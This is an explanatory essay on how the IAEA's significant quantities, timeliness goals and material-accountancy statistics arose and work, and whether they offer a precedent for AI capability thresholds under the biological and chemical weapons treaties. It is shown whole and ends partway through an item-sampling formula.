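# The IAEA's significant quantities and timeliness goals as a precedent for AI capability thresholds

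## What the weapons treaties forbid and what a detection goal adds

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states which gave up nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Its system of checks, called safeguards, sets numerical standards for inspectors. The significant quantity (SQ) is the approximate amount of a nuclear material at which the possibility of making an explosive device cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, it is eight kilograms. The timeliness goal is the target time for detecting an abrupt diversion of one SQ. Diversion means the undeclared removal of nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons or unknown purposes.

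Neither number appears in the NPT. The treaty forbids a purpose, making nuclear weapons. The biological and chemical weapons treaties forbid purposes in much the same way, but they have no close counterpart to the SQ. This gap matters more now because of artificial intelligence (AI). A model that can teach a student biology or chemistry might also help someone who wants a weapon. AI developers have begun to define levels of dangerous capability at which they promise to take more precautions. Whether these levels could do for the biological and chemical weapons treaties what the SQ does for the NPT depends on what the treaties forbid and what kind of number the SQ is.

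### The same material, lawful and unlawful

Article II of the NPT commits each state without nuclear weapons not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or accept help in making them. Article III.1 requires these states to accept IAEA safeguards on all the uranium, thorium and plutonium in their peaceful nuclear activities, so that the agency can verify their compliance. But Article IV preserves every party's "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Article III.3 requires that safeguards not hamper a country's economic or technological development. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

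Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, point out that the NPT does not ban military uses that involve no explosion, such as reactors that power naval vessels. Uranium that may not go into a bomb may therefore lawfully power a submarine.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, makes its ban depend more openly on purpose. Article I, quoted in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, bars states from developing, producing, stockpiling or keeping germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ...". A second clause bars weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The article gives no figure for these quantities. A vaccine laboratory may keep a dangerous organism if the amount fits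 the work, which somebody has to judge.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) spells the same idea out at greater length. Article II, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) publishes it, counts every toxic chemical and its precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and even then only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. Munitions and equipment specifically designed for the release of such chemicals count as weapons too. The permitted purposes are:

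- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

Under this rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, the treaty bans an agent by its intended purpose. OPCW's *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, a fact sheet from 2000, explains that the convention lists the permitted purposes rather than the prohibited ones. A toxic chemical meant for any other purpose is a weapon, whether or not it appears in the convention's schedules of named chemicals. Chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide were all used as weapons in the First World War, and all go into ordinary commercial products today. Purpose also matters for riot control agents, which police may use but armies may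 not use as a method of warfare.

Such a rule covers substances that had not been invented when diplomats wrote it, but it makes the inspector's job harder. An inspector who finds a bomb, or a shell built to spray a nerve agent, has found a violation, but a tank of chlorine is almost no evidence of one, because chlorine becomes a weapon only if someone plans to use it as one. The inspector can usefully ask whether the amount suits the stated business, but the answer is a judgement about someone else's intentions. *Chemical Warfare Agents*, a hazard profile from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists "None identified" under metrics and numeric limits. That somewhat overstates things, as the CWC does contain tonnages for particular purposes, but none of them marks the point at which peaceful use becomes hostile.

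Knowledge, like material, can serve peaceful or military purposes. The NPT commits its parties to the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses, but Article II forbids states without nuclear weapons to seek or receive help in making them. The BWC includes both a right to exchange information (Article X) and a ban on helping anyone acquire biological weapons (Article III). The same microbiology lesson could fall under either article, depending on how the student intends to use it.

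### How nuclear safeguards replaced purpose with missing material

The IAEA's first safeguards document, from 1961, defined diversion as the use of supplied material or equipment to further a military purpose or in breach of the supply agreement. Inspectors already used a simpler test in practice. As Carlson and colleagues describe it, inspectors who could confirm that the fuel was still in the reactor could conclude that nobody had diverted it, without having to know what the government wanted.

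The model agreement that followed the NPT built this shortcut into its stated objective. It is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. According to the title page of the IAEA reprint, the agency's Board of Governors asked for it to be the basis of negotiations with each state that had joined the NPT without nuclear weapons. Paragraph 2 gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, in order to verify that none of it goes to nuclear explosives. This wording still follows the treaty and is not specific enough for an inspector to work from.

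Paragraph 28 turns the purpose into a task by making the objective "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". The objective also includes deterring diversion through the risk of early detection.

Because of the phrase "purposes unknown", an unexplained absence of plutonium is enough to raise the alarm. Inspectors need not show that the material went into a bomb, or say where it went at all. Paragraph 29 makes accountancy the fundamental measure for detecting such a loss, supported by seals and cameras. Under paragraph 30, the inspectors' technical conclusion is a statement of the amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) in each accounting area over a given period, with the limits of accuracy. MUF is the difference between the amount recorded in the books and the amount measured.

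Paragraph 19 applies the same logic to the Board's decisions. The Board may act if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It does not have to find that a state built, or meant to build, a weapon. The Board must consider how much assurance the safeguards have given and offer the state every reasonable chance to clear the matter up. If the state fails to do so, the Board can report it to the UN Security Council. The burden of explanation therefore shifts from the inspector to the inspected state. This shift seems at least as important as the kilogram figures that came later, and anyone trying to copy the system could easily overlook it.

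Paragraph 28 gives no amount for "significant" and no interval for "timely". In *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, Bytchkov and Carlson judge the wording too technically imprecise for inspectors to apply. They write that in practice the agency restated it as the ability to detect, in a timely manner, the diversion of one SQ from a given facility or other location. The agency could then design inspections for each type of plant around that goal.

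Bytchkov and Carlson also argue that paragraph 2 states the objective of the whole agreement, while paragraph 28 states a technical objective for the procedures that serve it. By their account, practitioners called paragraph 28 "the safeguards objective" until 1991 and drew no clear line between the two. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* similarly treats the wording of paragraph 28 as a technical definition of what safeguards are for. Any number that stands in for a purpose can be met while the purpose is defeated. In theory, a state could pass every test under paragraph 28 at its declared plants while breaking the promise behind paragraph 2 somewhere else.

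### Four kinds of number

People who propose a "threshold" for AI often don't say what would happen if someone crossed it. Arms control and AI policy use at least four kinds of number, which differ in who is expected to act on them.

| Kind of number | Who must meet it | What crossing it means |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | The state or company under the rule | A breach, or a change of legal status |
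| Declaration threshold | The holder of the item | A duty to report, and often to admit inspectors |
| Detection goal | The inspectorate | A loss that inspectors should have been able to notice |
| Trigger for precautions | The holder of the item | A duty to protect it better, before any misuse |

The three treaties contain few legal limits of this kind. The clearest is in the CWC's Verification Annex, which allows each state to hold, for permitted purposes, at most one tonne in total of Schedule 1 chemicals, which have little or no peaceful use. A state that holds more is in breach, even if its reasons are peaceful. Parts of the convention's definition of a chemical weapons production facility also use a threshold of one tonne a year. The NPT has no equivalent limit for nuclear material. It does not cap the plutonium that a state may hold for peaceful purposes, and it forbids states without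 nuclear weapons from putting any into a bomb.

Declaration thresholds are more common. The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states told the IAEA that they would give at least ten days' notice before exporting more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons. An effective kilogram is a unit that weights material by type and enrichment. The threshold determines which exports they report, and exceeding it is not an offence. INFCIRC/153 also lets a state ask for small amounts to be exempt from safeguards.

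A detection goal specifies how much diverted material inspectors should be able to detect, how soon, and with what confidence. The SQ sets the amount. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) divides the inspection goal for a plant into two components. The quantity component requires inspectors to be able to conclude that no diversion of one SQ or more took place over an accounting period. The timeliness component covers abrupt diversion during the year. Both are standards for the inspectors' work. A state that diverted two kilograms of plutonium to a weapons programme would still have broken its agreement, although two kilograms is well below the SQ.

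The glossary, which has no legal status of its own, also warns against confusing SQs with critical masses. The SQ does not cover deterrence, which is also part of paragraph 28. The agency regards deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects deterrence to grow with its ability to detect diversion.

When IAEA analysts map the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb, they do not judge whether it intends to use any of them. A state's purpose still determines whether it has broken the law, but the IAEA can plan day-to-day inspections without assessing that purpose.

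A trigger for precautions applies earlier than the other three. It takes effect when an item becomes dangerous enough to need better security, even if nobody has lost, hidden or misused it. The item's owner must then act, and the trigger can work without an inspector.

### Capability thresholds, uplift and the three views

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which its developer promises stronger protections. That level might be the ability to give real help to a person with basic training who is trying to make a biological weapon. The protections can include filters on what the model will answer and tighter security around the model weights, the file of numbers that holds a trained model and is enough to run it. In the table's terms, a capability threshold is a trigger for precautions, usually one that a company sets for itself. To turn it into a detection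 goal, someone would have to add the three things that INFCIRC/153 and the SQ together provide: an outside inspector, a defined event for that inspector to detect, and a deadline for detecting it.

Many such thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much an AI model raises a person's success at a harmful task over what they could do without it. Measuring it requires comparing a group that has the model with a group that has only some baseline set of resources. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of people complete a task using only the internet and textbooks, and 15 per cent complete it when they also have the model. The uplift can be reported as five percentage points or as a 50 per cent increase in the success rate, which sounds larger. The result may also vary with who is tested, because a model might help novices a lot and experts not at all. Uplift therefore depends on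 the person and the task as well as the model, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium is the same amount whoever holds it.

An AI capability threshold may also have to cover people whom nuclear safeguards were never meant to watch. The IAEA makes its safeguards agreements with states, and the significant quantity describes what a state might divert. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* warns that chemical weapons could return through criminal groups and lone individuals as well as state programmes, and through production in domestic settings as well as in converted plants. Anyone setting a numerical threshold for AI would have to specify whose success it measures.

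There are three main views about what to do. Some people would make developers' capability thresholds the detection goals that the biological and chemical treaties lack, with outsiders checking whether a model has reached them. Others prefer a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or a proposed control applies, because computation is easier to count. A third group would keep the general purpose criterion and go on judging purpose without a number, since a weapon made with an AI model's help is already as unlawful as any other.

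The three disagree about whether anyone can account for knowledge and software the way inspectors account for plutonium, whether uplift can be measured well enough to set a threshold, and whether a warning would arrive in time and reach someone with the power to act. The answers bear on whether a number could do for AI and the biological and chemical treaties what the significant quantity did for the NPT, by giving inspectors something to look for when they cannot see a purpose.

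## How the nuclear numbers were chosen in the 1970s

By the mid-1970s, the lack of figures in paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153 had become awkward. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, though it used no material under IAEA safeguards, and suppliers agreed to sell several more countries the technology for enriching uranium or for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing). An IAEA booklet for non-specialists (1983) lists these events among the causes of a new anxiety about the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries with large civil nuclear industries were also joining the NPT. West Germany, Italy and other members of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, ratified it in 1975, and Japan in 1976.

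The agency also had to account for its own work. From 1977 it summarised its inspectors' conclusions for the Board and, according to its *Bulletin*, used outside consultants to help write the criteria for judging inspection reports. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission complained that one of the agency's summaries gave no criteria for adequacy. The IAEA had rated its verification adequate in two states with bulk-handling plants, which process nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas. Elsewhere it wrote that verification in states with such plants "had not yet reached the high verification standards set as a target", but it gave no number that would let an outsider tell how far short it had fallen.

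### SAGSI and its four quantities

The consultants were the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), which the IAEA's Director General set up in 1975. Carlson, who chaired the group from 2001 to 2006, writes in *SAGSI* that it began with ten experts, whom the Director General chose from member states' nominations. They served as individuals, but only with their governments' consent, and such nominees usually belong to their own country's safeguards establishment. Carlson values the group partly as a "reality check" on what member states will accept. One of its first jobs was to interpret the undefined terms in INFCIRC/153.

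SAGSI worked on this for several years, by the account that the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center published, and decided that four quantities needed a value:

- the significant quantity;
- the detection time, or how long a diversion may go unnoticed;
- the detection probability, or the chance of noticing a real diversion;
- the false alarm probability, or the chance of reporting a diversion that did not happen.

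The first two quantify terms in paragraph 28, and the third quantifies its phrase "risk of early detection". The paragraph does not mention false alarms, but inspectors who rely on imperfect measurements will sometimes accuse an innocent state, so the agency had to decide how often it could tolerate that.

In 1977 SAGSI gave its estimates to the IAEA's Director of Safeguards. It described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating safeguards, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on those terms. The IAEA then presented the goals to the Board in its safeguards report for 1977. Six years later it still called them provisional and said it would use them until it had developed better ones.

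The IAEA also wrote in the booklet that the four parameters "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms", so whoever selects them has to weigh policy as well. No experiment can show, for example, whether a detection probability of 90 or 95 per cent is right, because the answer depends on how much assurance other governments want and on what would deter a state tempted to cheat. The agency acknowledged that it could not know how such a state would perceive the risk of detection.

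The choice of detection times also left room for judgement. SAGSI started from the conversion time, the estimated time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a device if it had already prepared and tested everything else. It estimated seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, and about a year for natural or low enriched uranium. It then advised a detection time "of the same order of magnitude", which the IAEA took to mean a factor of one to three. For metal, this allows a detection time of anywhere from a week to a month.

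### Eight kilograms, ten years earlier

The best-known figure is older than SAGSI. The IAEA's booklet gives 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of very highly enriched uranium as the "threshold amounts" for making a single explosive device, allowing for unavoidable losses in manufacture. A footnote cites an October 1967 report by the UN Secretary-General, which predates the NPT.

That report, the United Nations' *Effects of the Possible Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), was the unanimous work of twelve consultants from twelve countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, France and India. The General Assembly had asked about the effects of nuclear weapons and the security and economic implications of acquiring them, but not about what an inspector should be able to detect. To address the economic question, an annex covers the price of warheads, bombers and missiles, and estimates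 that a modest force would cost at least $1,700 million over ten years.

When the IAEA borrowed the figures for its significant quantities, it kept the weights but applied them to a much wider range of material. Its threshold amounts describe nearly pure weapons material: plutonium that is more than 95 per cent one isotope, and uranium enriched to at least 90 per cent. The significant quantity for enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates, in any uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. At exactly 20 per cent, that is 125 kilograms of uranium.

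### The State Department's cable

Lyman (2025), in *'HALEU' type of Uranium and Weapons risk*, writes of the "murky origins" of the IAEA system and considers a declassified American document important to understanding them. The document is SECY-78-93, *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles as Detailed in State Cable* (Shea and Smith, 1978), a paper of 14 February 1978 addressed to the NRC's commissioners. In it, Shea and Smith, two of the commission's office directors, explained how the State Department came to send a cable on safeguards goals without the NRC's clearance.

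During 1977 an informal group of officials from the State Department, the Department of Energy, the NRC and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) met to prepare advice for Carl Bennett, the American on SAGSI. (SAGSI's members may have served as individuals, but Shea and Smith called Bennett "the US representative".) Officials wanted to send a cable setting out the government's views before SAGSI met on 28 September, but ACDA missed the deadline. The State Department sent it on 23 October, two days before talks in Europe on safeguards in the Euratom countries.

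The surviving copy of the cable is hard to read, but the NRC staff repeated its main figures in typed comments. The table lists them beside the values the IAEA gave in 1983.

| | State Department cable, October 1977 | IAEA, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 25 kg | 25 kg |
| Uranium-235 in low enriched uranium | 75 kg (100 kg also acceptable) | 75 kg |
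| Where "highly enriched" begins | 10% (20% also acceptable) | 20% |
| Detection probability | 95–99% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, 90% for low enriched uranium | 90–95% |
| False alarm probability | 1–5% | Under 5% |
| Time to detect a loss of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | One week | Two to three weeks, as a goal for inspections |

The amounts are the same in both columns. The IAEA's other criteria were looser than the State Department had proposed, most clearly for detection time and the probability of detection.

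The cable's amounts referred to material missing anywhere in a state over a year. For a single plant, the goal would be the lower of that amount and a fixed share of the plant's material. The drafters also suggested a formula for combining the two limits, the reciprocal of the sum of their reciprocals. If both limits were 8 kilograms, the formula would give 4. They wanted a minimum as well, so that inspectors would not waste effort on plants with very little material.

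### What the NRC staff objected to

According to Shea and Smith, the criteria came mainly from ACDA. "No formal study or analyses had been conducted" for them, and nobody had rigorously checked whether they were consistent with one another. On 7 October the NRC's safeguards office had suggested that the government write a report to support the figures. The other agencies apparently thought there was no time because they wanted a US position on record before the European talks.

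Shea and Smith were not neutral, since the other agencies had rejected several of the NRC's main comments and then gone ahead without it. But they were writing a confidential paper for their own commissioners, and their account of the 7 October meeting is consistent with the claim that no study existed.

In comments attached to the paper, the staff first asked whether goal quantities were worth having. They accepted that such numbers help to set how often inspections take place, to show where inspectors should be present continuously, and to identify the countries and plants the Board should be told about. They did not think inspectors needed them to verify flows of material or discrepancies in the accounts. They also warned that governments might turn against the whole idea of setting goals if these proved impractical and badly thought out, and that people might take a goal to mean that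 anyone could divert smaller amounts "without any safeguards concern".

The staff returned to the second danger, insisting in a heading that goal quantities were not "tolerable diversion quantities". They feared that the wording for single plants might suggest that a plant holding less than the goal needed no safeguards. They also worried about repeated small diversions, which can add up to enough material for a weapon. The IAEA later answered part of this concern by explaining that its chance of detecting a loss shrinks as the loss gets smaller but does not drop to zero below the goal. This is statistically true, but readers can still treat the goal as an allowance. An AI capability threshold invites the same misreading, because people may assume that a model just below it is safe.

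The larger dispute was over whether the goals could be met. The State Department had addressed this in advance in its cable, where it described the figures as goals to work towards and argued that governments should not redefine them merely to reflect what inspectors could currently do. Any shortfall would then show how much more money and research the IAEA needed. In a proposed action plan among the NRC's released papers, American officials conceded that safeguards did not always provide the desired "sensitivity, certainty or timeliness".

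The NRC staff agreed that a goal should serve as a target, but wanted it to be "achievable by some perceived means in some reasonable time frame", and they found nothing in the cable about the means. They thought the plutonium goal might be out of reach in any country with a reprocessing plant that handled 100 tonnes or more of spent fuel a year. Rough arithmetic supports them. Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors is about 1 per cent plutonium, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, so a 100-tonne plant would process about a tonne of plutonium a year. In 1983 the IAEA put typical measurement uncertainty in bulk plants at around 1 per cent. For a tonne of plutonium, that is 10 kilograms, which is more than the amount inspectors were supposed to detect.

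With a given set of instruments, the probabilities of detection and false alarm rise together, because an inspector who sounds the alarm at smaller discrepancies catches more real losses but also accuses more innocent states. Only better measurement can improve both. If errors follow a bell curve, catching an 8-kilogram loss 95 per cent of the time with 5 per cent false alarms requires a standard error of about 2.4 kilograms or less. Catching it 99 per cent of the time with 1 per cent false alarms, which the cable's ranges also covered, requires about 1.7 kilograms or less. The staff warned that some combinations might be "virtually impossible" and asked for an analysis of the measurements that each would require.

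They also doubted the one-week target because they questioned whether INFCIRC/153 gave the IAEA enough authority for the surveillance it would require. They agreed in principle with another demand in the cable, that no unreported material should enter or leave certain plants without inspectors' knowledge, but thought it impractical because inspectors might have to watch whole sites continuously and search every person and package going in or out.

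The staff also thought some of the figures were inconsistent. They saw no reason why low enriched uranium should have a lower detection probability than plutonium. They also didn't see why its goal quantity was only three or four times that for highly enriched uranium, when nobody can make a bomb directly from low enriched uranium in any quantity. They concluded that either the quantity for low enriched uranium was too low or the one for highly enriched uranium was too high. They also noticed that a limit for a whole state is stricter than the same limit for each plant. A state with ten plants could lose 7 kilograms of plutonium at each, 70 in all, without exceeding an 8-kilogram limit at any of them. The IAEA later acknowledged this but thought it unattractive to a cheating state, because so many people at so many plants would have to take part.

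In practice the agency compromised on whether detection goals had to be attainable. It kept one significant quantity as the official goal regardless of what its instruments could detect, which preserved the State Department's fixed standard. But inspectors worked to a goal for each plant that depended on what was technically feasible, which was closer to what the NRC staff had wanted. A body setting detection goals for AI could also set both kinds of goal, provided that it published the gap between them.

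### What remains undocumented

Shea and Smith wrote "no formal study" about the American cable, not about the significant quantity itself. SAGSI may have had its own analysis. Its reports are confidential to the Director General and the IAEA's staff, and Carlson writes that by long-standing policy the staff do not share them even with the Board. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the group weighed the alternatives or whether it recalculated the amounts.

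American influence on SAGSI is uncertain too. The cable went out after the September meeting, so it cannot have shaped what was said there, although Bennett may well have brought the same views with him. The matching figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are weak evidence of influence, because both could have come from the 1967 report. The IAEA's footnote cites that report without a page number or a calculation.

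The figure for low enriched uranium, 75 kilograms of uranium-235, is harder to trace. The IAEA points out that about ten tonnes of natural uranium contain this amount. Ten tonnes is a convenient round number, but that does not explain the choice. The State Department would have accepted 100 kilograms just as readily, so it was presumably not relying on a precise calculation.

The IAEA nonetheless put the provisional values of 25 and 75 kilograms into its first safeguards glossary in 1980, and they remain the basis of its inspection goals, as Lyman notes in a passage quoted in Moore (2025), *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

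## How a significant quantity and a timeliness goal direct inspections

The IAEA gives the full list of significant quantities in its 2022 glossary:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
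| Thorium | 20 tonnes of thorium |

(In Moore's online copy of the table, both uranium-235 figures appear by mistake as uranium-233.)

Plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium are "direct-use" materials, meaning that a state could make the core of a device from them without enriching them further or first transforming them in a reactor. Low enriched uranium, natural uranium and thorium are "indirect-use" materials, and the IAEA sets larger SQs and longer timeliness goals for them. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent enrichment. Just below that level, one SQ is about 375 kilograms of uranium, three times as much as at 20 per cent, although the two materials are almost identical.

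### What "cannot be excluded" means

The words "cannot be excluded" make the definition of the SQ cautious. It is enough that the agency can't rule out a particular state making a device from 8 kilograms of plutonium; it doesn't have to show that the state could. A developer that worded an AI capability threshold the same way would have to act once its tests could no longer rule out that a model would seriously help a weapon-maker, which might be well before anyone had demonstrated such help.

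Moore objects to two common descriptions of a significant quantity, as the minimum needed for a device and as roughly the amount in one Nagasaki-type weapon. He notes that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

An SQ is different from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount of a material that can sustain a chain reaction. Critical mass depends on physical conditions such as shape and density. The SQ is a planning figure for material when it goes missing, so it allows for the scrap and residue that a state would lose in making metal parts.

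A state may hold more than one significant quantity without being in breach, but a larger stock gives inspectors more work, because they must still be able to notice if 8 kilograms disappear.

### Conversion times and timeliness goals

How soon inspectors should detect a diversion depends on the form of the material. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA estimates conversion times for four groups of materials. The table lists these times alongside the timeliness goals from the 2001 edition.

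| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides, nitrates or other compounds, in unirradiated mixtures, or in scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment; thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

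Pure compounds take closer to one week, and mixtures and scrap closer to three. Irradiated fuel takes longer because someone must first separate the plutonium or uranium from intensely radioactive waste. Low enriched uranium takes longer still, since it needs further enrichment.

Like SAGSI's original estimates, these conversion times assume that the state has everything else ready, including the plants. They also leave out the time to move the material to the plant and assemble the device. Both choices make the estimates shorter, which suits an inspector planning for the worst case.

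The timeliness goals are less strict. In the 2001 edition, the IAEA wrote that detection time should correspond approximately to conversion time. For irradiated fuel and low enriched uranium, the goals match the top of the range of estimated conversion times. For metal, the one-month goal is three to four times the estimated conversion time, so a state that had made all these preparations could finish the metal parts before the next check was due. Whether one month is soon enough depends on what other governments could do with the warning, and AI thresholds raise the same question.

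The IAEA may accept longer intervals between inspections in states that have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement of the INFCIRC/153 type and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency must also have concluded that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activity, and must keep renewing that conclusion. The reasoning seems to be that the short conversion times assume a hidden plant already exists. If inspectors have good grounds to think there is no such plant, they can inspect less often, because diverted material would take longer to become a weapon.

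### From goals to a calendar of visits

The IAEA plans inspections around two ways a state could take an SQ. In an abrupt diversion, the state removes it in a single action. In a protracted diversion, the state removes small amounts that add up to an SQ over a material balance period, the interval between full stocktakings, usually a year. The timeliness goals address abrupt diversion. Protracted diversion falls under the quantity component of the inspection goal, which inspectors check when the plant closes its accounts for the period.

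A store of separated plutonium therefore needs a full check once a year and an interim check in each of the other months. A spent fuel pond needs a check about every three months. For a plant that handles only low enriched uranium, the annual full check can be enough to meet the timeliness goal, although inspectors may make other visits to verify shipments or look for undeclared enrichment.

INFCIRC/153 also limits how much inspecting the agency may do. A plant gets at most one routine inspection a year if neither its stock nor its yearly throughput exceeds five effective kilograms. (For plutonium, an effective kilogram is simply a kilogram.) Above that, the limits are set in person-days, each a day on which one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours. Reactors and sealed stores have a ceiling of 50 person-days a year. For other plants that hold plutonium or uranium enriched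 above 5 per cent, the ceiling is 30 times the square root of the amount in effective kilograms, though never less than 450 person-days. An unsealed store with 400 kilograms of plutonium could receive up to 600 person-days of routine inspection a year, compared with 50 if it were sealed.

The legal limit on inspection rises with the square root of the stock, so a plant with four times as much plutonium has a limit only twice as high. The amount that inspectors must be able to notice stays at 8 kilograms. Within the limit, the agency must keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards.

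The agency normally gives operators at least 24 hours' notice of an inspection at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice at others, but it may carry out some routine inspections unannounced. At fuel fabrication plants, it makes short-notice visits on random dates. The operator regularly files declarations in a secure electronic mailbox, so inspectors can compare the plant with a record that the operator wrote before knowing the date of the visit.

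### Material accountancy

The annual check depends on bookkeeping. Operators divide each plant into material balance areas, with measuring points where material enters, leaves or stays in storage. For each area and period, they calculate the material unaccounted for:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the stock expected from the records, and the closing stock is what the operator measures. "Receipts" covers anything that increases the stock, including plutonium formed in a reactor, and "shipments" covers anything that reduces it, including measured waste and radioactive decay. The calculation works because removing plutonium from a plant reduces the amount left there, whereas copying a computer file leaves the original in place.

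Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 150, ships 140 and measures 107 at the end. The books show 110 kilograms, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kilograms.

The significance of those 3 kilograms depends on the kind of plant. Where material comes as separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and any other figure suggests an accounting mistake or missing material. In bulk plants, a non-zero MUF is normal because scales and chemical analyses have errors and some material stays in pipes and filters. The MUF can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

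Inspectors therefore compare the MUF with its standard error, written σ, which combines the measurement errors of all four terms in the equation. The IAEA mentions alarm limits of two or three standard errors on either side of zero, depending on how many false alarms it will accept. If σ in the invented plant is 1.25 kilograms, a MUF of 3 kilograms is 2.4 standard errors. Inspectors would investigate it if the limit were two standard errors but not if it were three.

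### The smallest loss that accountancy can detect

The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect follows from the same comparison. The calculation assumes that measurement errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the inspector is looking only for losses. If nothing is missing, the MUF varies around zero and exceeds 1.645σ 5 per cent of the time. The inspector therefore keeps false alarms to 5 per cent by raising an alarm only when the MUF exceeds 1.645σ.

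Now suppose that someone removes an amount L and leaves the books as they were. The MUF then varies around L. The inspector will catch the loss 95 per cent of the time if L lies a further 1.645σ above the alarm level:

L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

The smallest loss that the inspector can detect with 95 per cent probability, at a 5 per cent false alarm rate, is thus about 3.3 times the standard error of the MUF. For plutonium, the limit on the standard error is therefore 8 kilograms divided by 3.3, or about 2.4 kilograms. If the standard error were 5 kilograms, the same test would detect an 8-kilogram loss slightly less than half the time.

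In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA wrote that it usually set the false alarm rate at 5 per cent or less, and the example in the 2022 edition is 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, with the detection probability still at 95 per cent, the detectable loss rises to about 4σ, so the standard error must fall to about 2 kilograms.

How much material a plant can handle within these limits depends on the quality of its measurements. The IAEA publishes expected errors for closing a balance, based on operating experience from the 1970s:

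| Type of plant | Expected standard error, as a share of the material |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Reprocessing, uranium | 0.8% |
| Reprocessing, plutonium | 1% |
| Separate scrap store | 4% |
| Separate waste store | 25% |

If the measurement error is 0.5 per cent of the balance, an error of 2.4 kilograms corresponds to a balance of about 490 kilograms of plutonium. At 1 per cent, it corresponds to about 240 kilograms, roughly a quarter of the plutonium a 100-tonne reprocessing plant would process in a year. The SQ for low enriched uranium allows a much larger balance. By the same calculation, a plant that makes fuel of 4 per cent enrichment could have roughly 190 tonnes of uranium in a single balance, and the loss of one SQ would still be detectable.

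Random errors tend to cancel out over repeated measurements, but systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, do not, because they shift every reading in the same direction. Operators can also close the balance more often, so that less material passes through in each period. The IAEA calls this near-real-time accountancy. But operators cannot always measure the material inside the equipment while the plant is running, so they must sometimes estimate it, which introduces another error.

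Inspectors also add up the material unaccounted for (MUF) over successive periods. A state that removed 2 kilograms a year might pass each annual test, but its losses would accumulate while random errors partly cancelled out. A persistent measurement bias at a plant where nothing was taken would produce a similar trend, so inspectors can use the running total to decide where to look, but not to prove that material was removed.

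### Checking items against the books

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is useful only if the operator's records are accurate. The state could remove plutonium, record the true closing stock and hope that the loss would pass as measurement error, which the IAEA calls diversion into MUF. It could also keep the missing plutonium on the books, so that the operator's own MUF would show no loss. Inspectors can expose that deception only by measuring containers themselves and comparing the results with the operator's declarations.

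They rarely need to measure everything. The IAEA uses this formula for the number of items to check, rounded up:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

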